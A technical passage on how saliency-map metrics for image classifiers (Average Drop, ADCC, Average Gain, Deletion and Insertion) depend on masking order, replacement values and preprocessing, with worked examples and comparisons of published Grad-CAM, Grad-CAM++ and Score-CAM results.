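The printed code also contains two settings that a formula would not show. First, it leaves out any image whose map contains invalid numbers, which can happen when software rescales an all-zero map and divides 0 by 0. Another evaluator might treat such a map as a fully masked image and record a drop close to 100%. If this affected two images in a hundred and the others averaged 30%, the average drop would be 30% with those images left out and about 31.4% with them included. Second, the softmax step is optional. Without it, a user would presumably be measuring drops in raw logits, where a fall from 10 to 8 counts as 20% even if the probability hardly changes.

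### The effect on rankings is unmeasured

No published experiment appears to have scored the same maps with both masking orders, so nobody knows how far the choice moves Average Drop, in which direction, or whether it changes the ranking of methods. Papers report conflicting Average Drops for the same method and network, and masking order is one of several possible causes. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, avoids mixing incompatible metric numbers, which is sensible while settings like this one are unknown.

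The closest experiment tested networks that predict how people would rate a photograph's technical quality. *Bridging the Gap Between Saliency Prediction and Image Quality Assessment* (2024) covered parts of each photograph with black and, separately, with the ImageNet mean colour. It chose the parts using Grad-CAM maps and predictions of where people look. Covering the important areas hurt the networks' predictions more than covering the unimportant ones. But the study filled areas completely instead of fading them, and it didn't rank saliency methods, so its results don't settle the question about Average Drop.

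The order of masking and normalisation can't affect all methods equally. The gap between the two versions, averaged over the picture, is (1 − average mask value) · mean, so it is larger for compact maps than for diffuse ones. Poppi and colleagues report a Complexity score that amounts to the average value of the map, which on ResNet-50 is 22.24% for Grad-CAM and 43.99% for Grad-CAM++. Changing the order would therefore shift the average red value of the masked photographs by 96 grey levels for Grad-CAM and 69 for Grad-CAM++.

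Fading to black takes the picture further from the average brightness of the training images, which may penalise compact maps. However, a network's confidence doesn't follow brightness in any simple way. The training images included dark photographs, but probably very few objects surrounded by a smooth grey haze.

Some saliency methods, such as Score-CAM, use masking themselves, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights that maximise the class logit on the masked image. If such a method fades the image to grey and the metric fades it to black, the method has been tuned to a different test from the one used to score it. Grad-CAM has no internal mask to match or conflict with the metric's. A fair comparison would have to report results for masking both before and after normalisation for every method, at least until someone shows that the order doesn't affect the ranking.

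### High scores for an uninformative map

A map of all ones gets a perfect Average Drop whatever the masking order. Poppi and colleagues demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top-left pixel, regardless of the image, class or network. The table compares Fake-CAM with three real methods on VGG-16, using all the validation images. All figures are percentages.

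| Method | Average Drop | Average Increase | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM beats every real method on the first two scores. Its map changes only one pixel, but Average Increase counts any rise in confidence. Such a small change raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it, so nearly half of the images count as improvements. A map made entirely of ones would score 0% on Average Increase, because the confidence would never change.

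A reimplementation of Fake-CAM should use the finished map as described, which is 1 everywhere except the corner, rather than the printed weights. Poppi and colleagues give each of the N feature maps a weight of 1/N at every position except the corner. In the ordinary CAM formula, those weights produce the average of the feature maps, not a map of ones. The reported Complexity of 100% fits only the map of ones.

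A test by Zhang and colleagues raises a different doubt. They used the labelled object box as the map for VGG16, leaving the object fully visible and masking everything else, and got an Average Drop of 67.2%. When they masked the object and kept only the background, Average Drop was 44.0%, so by this score hiding the object does less harm than hiding its surroundings.

They take the result as evidence that locating the object and explaining the classifier are separate tasks, since the network also uses the context. This reading is reasonable, but a box-shaped mask also creates a large flat area with sharp edges, and the network's response to these may cause part of the fall in confidence. Repeating the test with both black and grey masks would help to separate the two explanations.

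### Two proposed remedies

Poppi and colleagues' answer to Fake-CAM is a combined score called ADCC, from Average Drop, Coherency and Complexity. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a second map, which the same method computes from the masked image. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Complexity, the average map value, penalises maps that highlight everything. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three after turning them so that higher is better:

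ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

For Score-CAM on VGG-16, ADCC is 3 / (1/0.9383 + 1/0.7973 + 1/0.7387), or 81.66%. A harmonic mean is low if any one of its terms is low, so Fake-CAM scores poorly. Its map has one zero among 50,176 pixels, so 1 − Complexity is 1/50,176 and ADCC is about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01. The zero pixel also keeps Coherency defined, because correlation is undefined for a constant map.

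The paper defines ADCC for a single image, but its VGG-16 figures match, to within 0.04 points, the formula applied to averages over the dataset. Computing ADCC for each image and then averaging can't give a higher result and will normally give a lower one, so a second team could fail to reproduce the published ADCC even with identical maps.

ADCC can also reverse the ranking given by Average Drop. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had the worst Average Drop of the four real methods tested, at 28.06%, and the best ADCC, at 76.09%. Its maps were much less complex than those of the other methods. Whether that makes them better explanations depends on whether a small highlighted area is good in itself, and ADCC builds in the assumption that it is by giving low complexity equal weight in a harmonic mean. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) defends combining the scores because single scores are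 vulnerable to trivial maps.

Average Gain instead measures how much the confidence rises. Fake-CAM often raises the confidence, but only by a tiny amount, so its Average Gain is close to 0. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on VGG16 and on ViT-B, a transformer. XGrad-CAM and Layer-CAM are also CAM methods.

| Method | Average Gain, VGG16 | Average Gain, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.6% | 0.4% |
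| Grad-CAM | 14.7% | 2.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| Score-CAM | 15.6% | 6.2% |
| Layer-CAM | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Opti-CAM | 71.2% | 18.0% |

Average Gain clearly separates Fake-CAM from the real methods on VGG16, but on ViT-B Fake-CAM ties with XGrad-CAM and beats Layer-CAM. Average Gain counts every fall in confidence as 0, so a map that changes nothing and a map that ruins the image get similar scores. In an extreme case on ViT-B, *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) reports an Average Gain of 0.2% and an Average Drop of 92.6% for a map made from the transformer's raw attention weights. Average Gain therefore means little unless Average Drop is reported with it.

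Opti-CAM maximises the class logit on the masked image, which is nearly the same as raising the confidence that Average Gain measures. This doesn't make its maps wrong, but its large lead is weak evidence that they explain the network better than Grad-CAM's.

Both remedies, Average Gain and ADCC, still depend on masking order. Average Gain contains the masked confidence O, just as Average Drop does. In ADCC, Coherency and Average Drop both use the masked image, and only Complexity is independent of it. The harmonic mean reduces the effect of a change in Average Drop but does not cancel it. If the other masking order raised Score-CAM's Average Drop on VGG-16 from 26% to 40% and left Coherency unchanged, its ADCC would fall from 81.7% to 75.3%. Score-CAM would then rank just behind Grad-CAM++, provided that the Grad-CAM++ score did not change.

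## Choosing what replaces deleted pixels

Deletion and Insertion remove pixels completely instead of fading them, so the network receives only the replacement in the removed areas. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both scores along with the RISE method, and researchers still rely on them. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a new saliency method.

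### The two algorithms

Deletion needs a network, an image, a saliency map and a number N of pixels to remove per step.

1. Run the network on the intact image and record the class score.
2. Set the N most important remaining pixels to 0.
3. Run the network again and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is 0.
5. Plot the scores against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

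Insertion uses the same loop, but each step copies the next N most important pixels from the original onto a blurred copy.

Suppose each Deletion step removes a quarter of the image's pixels, and the class score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.26, while averaging the five scores gives 0.30. This difference shrinks as the steps get smaller, but stopping early changes the result even when the steps are small. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. In the example, stopping at 50% and dividing the area by the fraction of pixels deleted gives 0.45.

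Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image as the starting canvas for Insertion because restoring pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and the network might classify an oval patch as a balloon. Blurring mostly avoids this, and it also gave every method a higher Insertion score. For Deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

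RISE sets deleted pixels "to 0" but doesn't specify the scale. Its discussion mentions "a constant gray level", which could mean zero after input normalisation or could just be a loose term for any constant. The gaps between methods are small enough for this to matter. On ResNet-50, LIME's Deletion score was 0.1217 and Grad-CAM's was 0.1232.

### Zero can mean black or grey

A two-pixel model shows how the meaning of zero can change which map is best. Let f = 2a + b, with pixel values a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the intact image scores 1.9. A good map for Deletion ranks first the pixel whose removal lowers the score more.

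| Replacement | Score without a | Score without b | Better first removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0 before normalisation) | 0.9 | 1.0 | a |
| Mean of 0.485 (0 after normalisation) | 1.87 | 1.485 | b |
| White | 2.9 | 2.0 | b |

Removing a pixel with weight w and value x lowers the score of a linear model by

w · (x − r)

where r is the replacement value. Pixel a has twice the weight of b, but its value is almost equal to the mean, so replacing it with the mean changes almost nothing. The better order switches at r = 0.1, which is a very dark grey (about 26 on the 0–255 scale).

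Something similar can happen in photographs when the replacement colour, whether black or grey, matches the object. If the picture shows a black cat on snow, replacing the cat's pixels with black leaves its shape and colour mostly unchanged, so a map that correctly marks the cat gets little credit.

Papers differ in what they put in place of deleted pixels. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) uses black, and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives grey as its example. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, fills the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm, which guesses the missing pixels from the rest of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) are unusually clear, explaining that they replace pixels with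 the dataset mean, which sets them to 0 because the network's inputs are standardised.

### Eleven replacements compared

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of replacement values, comparing 11 schemes in *Back to the Baseline*, a paper dated June 2024 but posted in December 2025. For Deletion, they scored more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet validation images. For Insertion, they used 14,000 explanations.

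| Type | Schemes |
|---|---|
| One colour | zero, dataset mean, dataset median, mean of the image, random colour |
| Noise | uniform from 0 to 1, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| Shuffled pixels | across the whole image, within a small area |
| Scrambled waves | magnitudes, phases |

The last row treats the image as a sum of waves and shuffles either their strengths or their positions.

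The Deletion ranking changed a lot with the replacement, so a researcher could pick a replacement that favours a particular method. The Insertion ranking was much more stable on the ResNet-50. In a repeat of the test on a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, Deletion was just as unreliable and Insertion was less stable than on the ResNet-50.

Even this paper doesn't state the scale of its replacement values. It lists zero and the dataset mean separately, so its inputs were presumably not centred on that mean. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, zero was black and the uniform noise covered the full range. If they ran from −1 to 1, zero was mid-grey and the same noise covered only the brighter half.

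### Why a linear model has no single best map

Picard and colleagues also prove two propositions about linear models, to show that the problem doesn't depend on the complexity of deep networks. The first is that if zero replaces the removed pixels, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion all achieve the best possible Deletion score. (Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records the fall in the class score.) On a linear model, all four rank pixels by weight times value, w · x, which is exactly how much the score falls when x becomes 0. Removing the pixel that causes the largest fall first is best because that fall lowers every later point on the curve.

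The two-pixel model fits this proposition in both encodings. On raw pixels, gradient times input is 1.0 for a and 0.9 for b, so a is deleted first, which is the best order when black replaces deleted pixels. On normalised pixels, it is 0.03 for a and 0.415 for b, so b is deleted first, which is the best order when the mean colour replaces them. An evaluator who computes the map on raw pixels but deletes pixels in the normalised image would get the worst possible order.

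The same condition applies to the other three methods. Integrated Gradients has to start from the same zero that the metric uses for deleted pixels, and Occlusion and RISE have to mask with it. The proof therefore depends on the method and the metric using the same value to represent missing pixels.

In the second proposition, the evaluator adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the selected pixels. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, used here without taking absolute values, are now optimal because the best order depends only on the weights. The best order does depend only on the weights, but theirs appears to be reversed. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a pixel raises the expected score by half the pixel's weight. In the two-pixel model, adding noise raises the score from 1.9 to an average of 2.9 for a and 2.4 for b. Lower scores are better in the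 deletion test, so b should go first, but the plain gradient puts a first. The proposition would hold for noise between −1 and 0.

This error doesn't undermine their main point. Unlike the best order for added noise, the best order for zero replacement depends on the pixel values, so in general no map is optimal for both. But the proposition describes noise added to the pixel, while the noise schemes in the experiment replace the pixel with noise. For a linear model, this has the same average effect as replacing the pixel with the noise's mean, which would be mid-grey for noise from 0 to 1.

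### Why Insertion looks stable

Picard and colleagues prove that the optimal methods for Deletion on a linear model are also optimal for Insertion. Insertion should therefore depend on the replacement as much as Deletion does, so they needed another explanation for its stability on the ResNet-50.

Researchers measured how unnatural each partly replaced image was to the network, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the Deletion score came from images that were still fairly natural. They conclude that Insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image look natural to the network, whatever replaces the deleted pixels.

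The shape of the two curves accounts for part of this difference. Suppose deleting the 10% of pixels that a good map ranks highest brings the class score almost to zero. Nearly all of the map's Deletion area then comes from images that are at least 90% intact. If restoring the same 10% returns the score to its full value, the Insertion area is spread over images that are 10% to 100% restored, including many patchwork images. The measurement is still a good reason to distrust Insertion, but it doesn't prove that unnatural images cause the stable ranking. Proving that would take an experiment that changed how natural the images were and kept the rest of the test the same.

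Two earlier papers made a similar argument. *Look at the Variance!* considers Insertion less relevant because it tests images close to the replacement. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers Deletion because it stays closer to the real photograph, and also found that Insertion favours more spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information early on. All three papers share an author, Thomas Fel, so they do not independently confirm each other.

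*Look at the Variance!* also reports Insertion scores for a random map. In one set of ImageNet results, the random map scored 0.233, which beat gradient times input at 0.194 and Occlusion at 0.154, but not RISE at 0.546.

### A replacement made for each network

According to Picard and colleagues, a good replacement removes the information in a region without making the image look unnatural to the network. They measured the removal of information by how far the network's logits fell. None of the existing replacements did well on both criteria, and those that removed more information generally produced more unnatural images. The network even classified some replacements confidently when they filled the whole image, so it did not treat them as empty.

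They propose generating a replacement image for each network. It should bring the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's biases contribute to the output:

minimise ‖g(image)‖²

where g is the network up to that point. The search keeps the strengths of the image's waves at the dataset average and changes only their positions, which makes the result look more like a natural photograph. In their tests, this image removed information more effectively than existing replacements while staying closer to the training data.

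One approach is to replace deleted pixels with pixels from the same image for every photograph, which avoids a problem with inpainting. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, an inpainting model would replace deleted snow with more snow, so the class score would hardly fall even though the saliency map correctly marked the snow as evidence. If the dog were deleted instead, the model might fill the gap with snow, which would add to the evidence for a husky.

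Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not find the best image, and that it improves the trade-off without removing it. The search also makes the image empty as a whole, but Deletion pastes pieces of it next to parts of a real photograph, where they may not be empty. Since every network needs its own image, a description such as "zero" or "blur" isn't enough to reproduce a published score. Researchers would have to release the image or the exact code that generated it. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking is correct.

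### Retraining the network

If the problem is that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network, one solution is to train on them. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), by Hooker and colleagues, computes a saliency map for every training image, replaces the pixels the map ranks as most important, and trains a new network on the altered images. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the map had marked the pixels that mattered.

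ROAR takes a lot of computation, because the evaluator has to train a network from scratch for each method and each share of removed pixels. As Tomsett and colleagues point out, it also scores only a method as a whole, not an individual map. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, add that each saliency method ends up with a different network, which makes the comparison less fair, and that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If a method's maps mark birds perfectly, every altered bird photograph has a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole.

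Hesse and colleagues propose a form of retraining that needs less computation. They divide the image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one random patch missing. Because the missing patch is random, its position gives no information about the class, and they can evaluate all saliency methods with one network. They then remove each patch in turn and compute the rank correlation between the fall in the class logit and the sum of the saliency map's values in that patch. They specify that they replace patches with zero after normalisation.

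The ranking of methods was very stable. It correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random replacement and at 0.96 with the ranking for blurred replacement. The network was fine-tuned separately for each replacement, and only one patch was removed at a time, so either or both could explain the stability.

Their results also show the limits of the linear argument. The zero reference for Integrated Gradients exactly matches their replacement for deleted pixels, but a version with a uniform reference scored higher and came first among the general-purpose methods. Real networks aren't linear, so matching the metric's replacement doesn't guarantee the best score.

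Fine-tuning changes the network that the maps are supposed to explain, but Hesse and colleagues found that the network's outputs and Grad-CAM maps stayed fairly similar. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. Fine-tuning took about seven hours. Their score doesn't measure detail within a patch or combined effects, such as when two eyes matter only if both are missing.

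### Blending from the neighbours

ROAD ("remove and debias") leaves the network unchanged and makes the replacement less conspicuous. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together, which produces a smooth transition across the gap.

Blending has an advantage that its name doesn't suggest. The weights add up to 1, so averaging and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then averaging:

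Σ w_i · (x_i − mean) / sd = (Σ w_i · x_i − mean) / sd

An evaluator who replaces deleted pixels with zero needs to know whether the original code did so before or after normalisation. With blending, the order affects only the size of the added noise, which depends on the scale of the pixel values.

However, a blended region still contains the broad colours of its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to blurring in Deletion for this reason, and Picard and colleagues' objection to replacing snow with snow also applies. If a network recognises sharks partly by blue water, blending over some of the water leaves blue water in its place. A method could then lose points for correctly marking the water.

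### Combining both removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed the Symmetric Relevance Gain, or SRG, to make rankings depend less on the replacement. The evaluator removes pixels once from the least important to the most important and once in the opposite order, using the same replacement, and subtracts the second area from the first. Picard and colleagues write this as

SRG = Insertion − Deletion

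The two terms fit because removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as Insertion, in reverse order. The DiffID score in the earlier comparison of Integrated Gradients variants has the same form.

Subtraction cancels any effect that doesn't depend on the order of removal. In the two-pixel model, both orders start at 1.9 and end at the same score (0 for black, 1.455 for the mean), so their curves differ only in the middle. There, a map that ranks a first gets a difference of 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 with black, but 1.485 − 1.87 = −0.385 with the mean. A map that ranks b first gets −0.1 and 0.385. Which map scores better still depends on the replacement, so SRG can't solve this part of the problem.

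Picard and colleagues found the same with a real network. They computed SRG for 12 saliency methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet-50, and its rankings were about as unstable as those from the separate scores. They accept that Blücher and colleagues achieved some stability, but attribute it to a narrow choice of replacements that all removed relatively little information. SRG may therefore still be useful when the replacements are mild, as long as the evaluator doesn't treat it as independent of which replacement is used.

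### How far the metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues tested replacement values on a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. In each image, they replaced up to 100 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, with either the dataset mean or random colours.

When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked first with the mean as the replacement, and SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to divide the output among the inputs, ranked first with random colours. This fits the algebra for linear models, where gradient times input on standardised images equals the amount the output falls when the mean replaces a pixel. But the network wasn't linear, so this may not be the whole explanation.

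Removing the least important pixels first nearly reversed the ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition now did best, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that maps resembling edge detection benefit because they give low scores to large areas of flat colour, which can be replaced with the mean with little effect. An edge detector never uses the network and so can't explain it, which makes this result a problem for anyone who reports only one removal order.

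Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether the metrics rank the methods consistently from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, when the mean replaced the deleted pixels. Using random colours instead, with the other settings unchanged, gave 0.22. A method with the best average score on a dataset can therefore still give a poor map for a particular image. They caution that testing one network can only show that such failures occur, not how common they are.

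Stassin and colleagues tested larger networks and more metrics. They added three dummy maps to the nine real methods: random numbers, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They compared the rankings for black, white, random and uniform replacement values. For Pixel Flipping, another name for Deletion, the correlation between the rankings from two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2. At 0.2, about 40% of method pairs are in the opposite order.

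Selectivity, which removes whole patches instead of scattered pixels, was far more stable, with correlations above 0.85. But this stability doesn't make it valid. Both Selectivity and Pixel Flipping ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, and no metric of this kind consistently ranked all three dummy maps low. For Pixel Flipping, one likely reason is that replacing scattered pixels damages an image wherever they are. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that both the isolated pixels themselves and the loss of the information they replace lower the class score.

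Different metrics didn't agree much either. Stassin and colleagues compared metrics that are all meant to measure whether a map reflects the network's behaviour. With black as the replacement, no pair correlated significantly on every network and dataset. The correlation between two metrics could also change with the replacement. For Pixel Flipping and the Monotonicity metric, it was −0.67 with white and −0.01 with uniform values.

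The scale of the replacement values may also have affected these results. Stassin and colleagues normalised their images with the ImageNet constants and drew random replacement values between 0 and 1. If their code inserted those values after normalisation, the red channel of the "random" pixels ran only from 124 to 182 on the 0–255 scale, so the test compared black and white with a narrow band of greys.

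## Reproducing a published baseline score

Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is a common baseline for new CAM methods, and its published Average Drop on ImageNet ranges from about 32% to about 90%. The highest figure comes from Wang and colleagues' tests of SS-CAM. The table compares four other papers. The last, *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021), introduces LIFT-CAM, which weights each feature map by its estimated contribution to the class score. All figures are percentages. A low drop and a high increase are good.

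| Source | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Drop, Score-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhay and colleagues | 46.56 | 36.84 | – | 13.42 | 17.05 | – |
| *Score-CAM* | 47.8 | 45.5 | 31.5 | 19.6 | 18.9 | 30.6 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 66.42 | 32.88 | 26.13 | 5.92 | 20.10 | 24.75 |
| Jung and Oh | 31.89 | 30.53 | 29.91 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.8 |

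The order on Average Drop is the same across the papers, with Score-CAM best, then Grad-CAM++, then Grad-CAM. But the size of the gaps varies. Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM by 9.7 points in the first paper, 2.3 in the second, 33.5 in the third and 1.4 in the fourth. The order itself changes on Average Increase, where Score-CAM comes first in two papers and last in Jung and Oh's.

Deletion and Insertion scores are no more consistent. The last three papers report both for VGG-16, and no two of them rank the three methods in the same order on either score. Grad-CAM has the worst Deletion score in two of the papers and the best in Jung and Oh's.

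### The disagreement is mostly about two methods

Poppi and colleagues and Jung and Oh also tested XGrad-CAM and a second network, ResNet-50. The table gives their Average Drops side by side.

| Method | VGG-16, Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16, Jung and Oh | ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50, Jung and Oh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 31.89 | 32.99 | 15.80 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 31.36 | – | 13.36 |
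| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 30.53 | 12.82 | 16.35 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 29.91 | 8.61 | 14.81 |

On VGG-16, the two papers' scores are within 4 points of each other for Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, but 35 points apart for Grad-CAM and 42 for XGrad-CAM. A different crop or different trained weights would affect all four methods, so either one seems unlikely to explain why only two of them have large gaps.

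Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM can give a feature map a negative weight, while Grad-CAM++ and the printed Score-CAM algorithm can't, so the handling of negative values is a good candidate for the cause of the discrepancy. If one team's code rescaled the maps to the range 0 to 1 without first setting negative cells to 0, more of the photograph would stay visible and Average Drop would probably fall. Both papers include the step that removes negative values, so that team's code would have to differ from its published formula. All-zero maps, which would give drops of nearly 100%, seem a less likely cause, because about half of the images would need one to raise the average from 31.89% to 66.42%.

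The ResNet-50 figures show a clearer discrepancy. Poppi and colleagues left XGrad-CAM out of their ResNet-50 results because it is equivalent to Grad-CAM on ResNets. In these networks, every cell of a feature map in the last layer has the same gradient, so how a method averages the gradients makes no difference. Jung and Oh nevertheless report 15.80% for one method and 13.36% for the other on the same number of images. Either an implementation departs from its formula or the two methods ran with different settings.

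Score-CAM has a similar problem in a test where the evaluator masks nothing. The test measures how much of a map's total weight falls inside the object's bounding box.

| Method | *Score-CAM*, 500 images | Jung and Oh, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 47.76% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.3% | 49.14% |
| Score-CAM | 63.7% | 51.14% |

Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++ shrinks from 14.4 points to 2.0. Score-CAM's internal masking or map normalisation could be the cause, but the metric's masking order can't be. Image selection should have had the opposite effect, because the Score-CAM experiment excluded photographs in which the object fills more than half the picture, and a high share is harder to reach when objects are small. This exclusion also means that the close agreement on the other two methods may be partly luck.

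### Settings that differ or are missing

The next table lists what each paper's account of its Average Drop experiment specifies.

| Setting | Chattopadhay and colleagues | *Score-CAM* | Poppi and colleagues | Jung and Oh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | validation set | 2,000 at random | all 50,000 | 1,000 at random |
| Trained weights | Caffe Model Zoo | PyTorch | not given | PyTorch |
| Target class | predicted | not given | not given | not given |
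| Class score | "confidence" | probability, judging by the notation | "confidence" | softmax |
| Extra muting | none mentioned | 50% of pixels | none mentioned | none mentioned |
| Map normalisation | not given | not given | not given | min-max |
| Masking order | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Resizing | not given | to 224 × 224 | resize, then central crop of 224 | not given |

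These figures do not show how much preprocessing contributes to the disagreement. Any two of the papers differ in several settings, and none varies one setting while holding the rest fixed.

A rough calculation can still limit how much some settings could have changed the score. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* explains that evaluators track the network's confidence in either the true class or the predicted class, and it reports both versions. VGG-16 predicts the right class for about 73% of ImageNet images, so the choice matters only for the other 27%. The drop for each image lies between 0% and 100%, so switching classes can't move the average by more than 27 points, which isn't enough to explain the whole 35-point difference for Grad-CAM. The true class probably gives the lower drop, because the predicted class by definition has the highest confidence on the full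 image and so has more room to fall.

Grad-CAM++ does much worse in the Score-CAM paper (45.5%) than elsewhere (31–37%), possibly because the evaluator mutes half the pixels. Grad-CAM++ maps are broader than Grad-CAM's, so they can lose more when every map is limited to half the image. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### How much a random sample can move the score

Before looking for a bug, it makes sense to ask whether chance could explain the difference. If the drop varies between images with a standard deviation of s, the average over n images has a standard error of

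s / √n

Each image's drop lies between 0 and 100, so the standard deviation across images can't exceed 50. The standard error of Average Drop is therefore at most 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 1.1 points for 2,000, whatever the network or method.

The supplement to Jung and Oh's paper gives a direct estimate of the variation between samples. They repeated their VGG-16 experiment on ten random samples of 1,000 images, and Grad-CAM's Average Drop ranged from 29.23% to 34.43%. The table gives the standard deviation across the ten samples, in percentage points, and the value the formula implies for 2,000 images.

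| Quantity | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Average Drop of Grad-CAM | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Gap in Average Drop between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average Increase of Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Gap in Average Increase between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If two teams follow the same procedure but each draw their own 1,000 images, their Average Drops for Grad-CAM should differ by no more than about 3.6 points 95% of the time. With 2,000 images each, the margin is about 2.5 points. A team that gets 34% where a paper reports 32% has therefore not failed to reproduce the score, but the 16-point difference between the Score-CAM paper and Jung and Oh is far too large to be due to chance.

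The gap between the two methods varies less across samples than either method's score, because both run on the same images and a hard image tends to worsen both scores. Grad-CAM++ had the lower Average Drop in all ten samples, by 1.69 to 3.92 points and by 3.08 on average. The main paper's gap of 1.36 is smaller than any of these, so the ten-sample average is the better target for anyone trying to reproduce the gap.

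On Average Increase, however, Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ in five of the ten samples and lost in the other five, so chance could explain why the papers disagree about which is better where the gap is small. This applies to the 0.7-point gap in the Score-CAM paper and the 0.9-point gap in Jung and Oh's main results, but not to the 14-point gap in Poppi and colleagues' results.

Matching a single published score can also be misleading. The Average Drop scores reported by Chattopadhay and colleagues and the Score-CAM paper differ by only 1.2 points for Grad-CAM, but by 8.7 points for Grad-CAM++. Their experiments therefore can't have been equivalent, and the close match on Grad-CAM is probably a coincidence.

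Publishing the list of image names removes sampling error from a reproduction. Using the whole validation set, as Poppi and colleagues did, also removes it.

### Tracing a difference to its source

If the difference is too large to be due to chance and the original code is available, an evaluator can run the original and new code on one photograph and compare their outputs stage by stage. The evaluator should feed the original's output from each stage into the next stage of the new code, so that an early error doesn't carry over and look like several later ones.

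1. **Input tensor.** A difference here points to decoding, colour order, resizing, cropping or input normalisation. If it is only a recoding, the confidences will still match once each network gets the tensor meant for it.
2. **Class confidence.** If the tensors match and the confidences don't, the likely causes are different trained weights, a different class number, or a logit in place of a probability. The network may also still be in training mode. VGG-16 uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, so two runs on the same image would then disagree with each other.
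3. **Raw map.** The comparison should use the small grid, before any enlargement or rescaling. A 7 × 7 grid against a 14 × 14 one means that the two versions read different layers. If the grids have the same size but different patterns, they probably differ in how they compute the gradients or handle negative values. A constant factor between the grids usually disappears in map normalisation.
4. **Masked image.** If the raw maps match, a first difference here comes from the enlargement, map normalisation, extra muting or masking order. With the ImageNet constants, a different masking order shows up as a red value of −2.12 in one version and 0 in the other wherever the map is 0.
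5. **Score for one image.** If both versions get the same two confidences but report different drops, they use different formulas. Suppose the confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The standard formula records a drop of 0%, and a version that doesn't cut off negative values records −20%.
6. **Average.** Identical scores for every shared image leave only the choice of images and the way of averaging. If one confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and another from 0.10 to 0.02, the mean of the two relative drops is 45%. Comparing the mean confidence before and after gives only 17%.

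A test on one photograph can miss a difference that affects only some images. It helps to include an image that the network misclassifies, because its predicted and true classes differ, and an image whose raw map has no positive cells.

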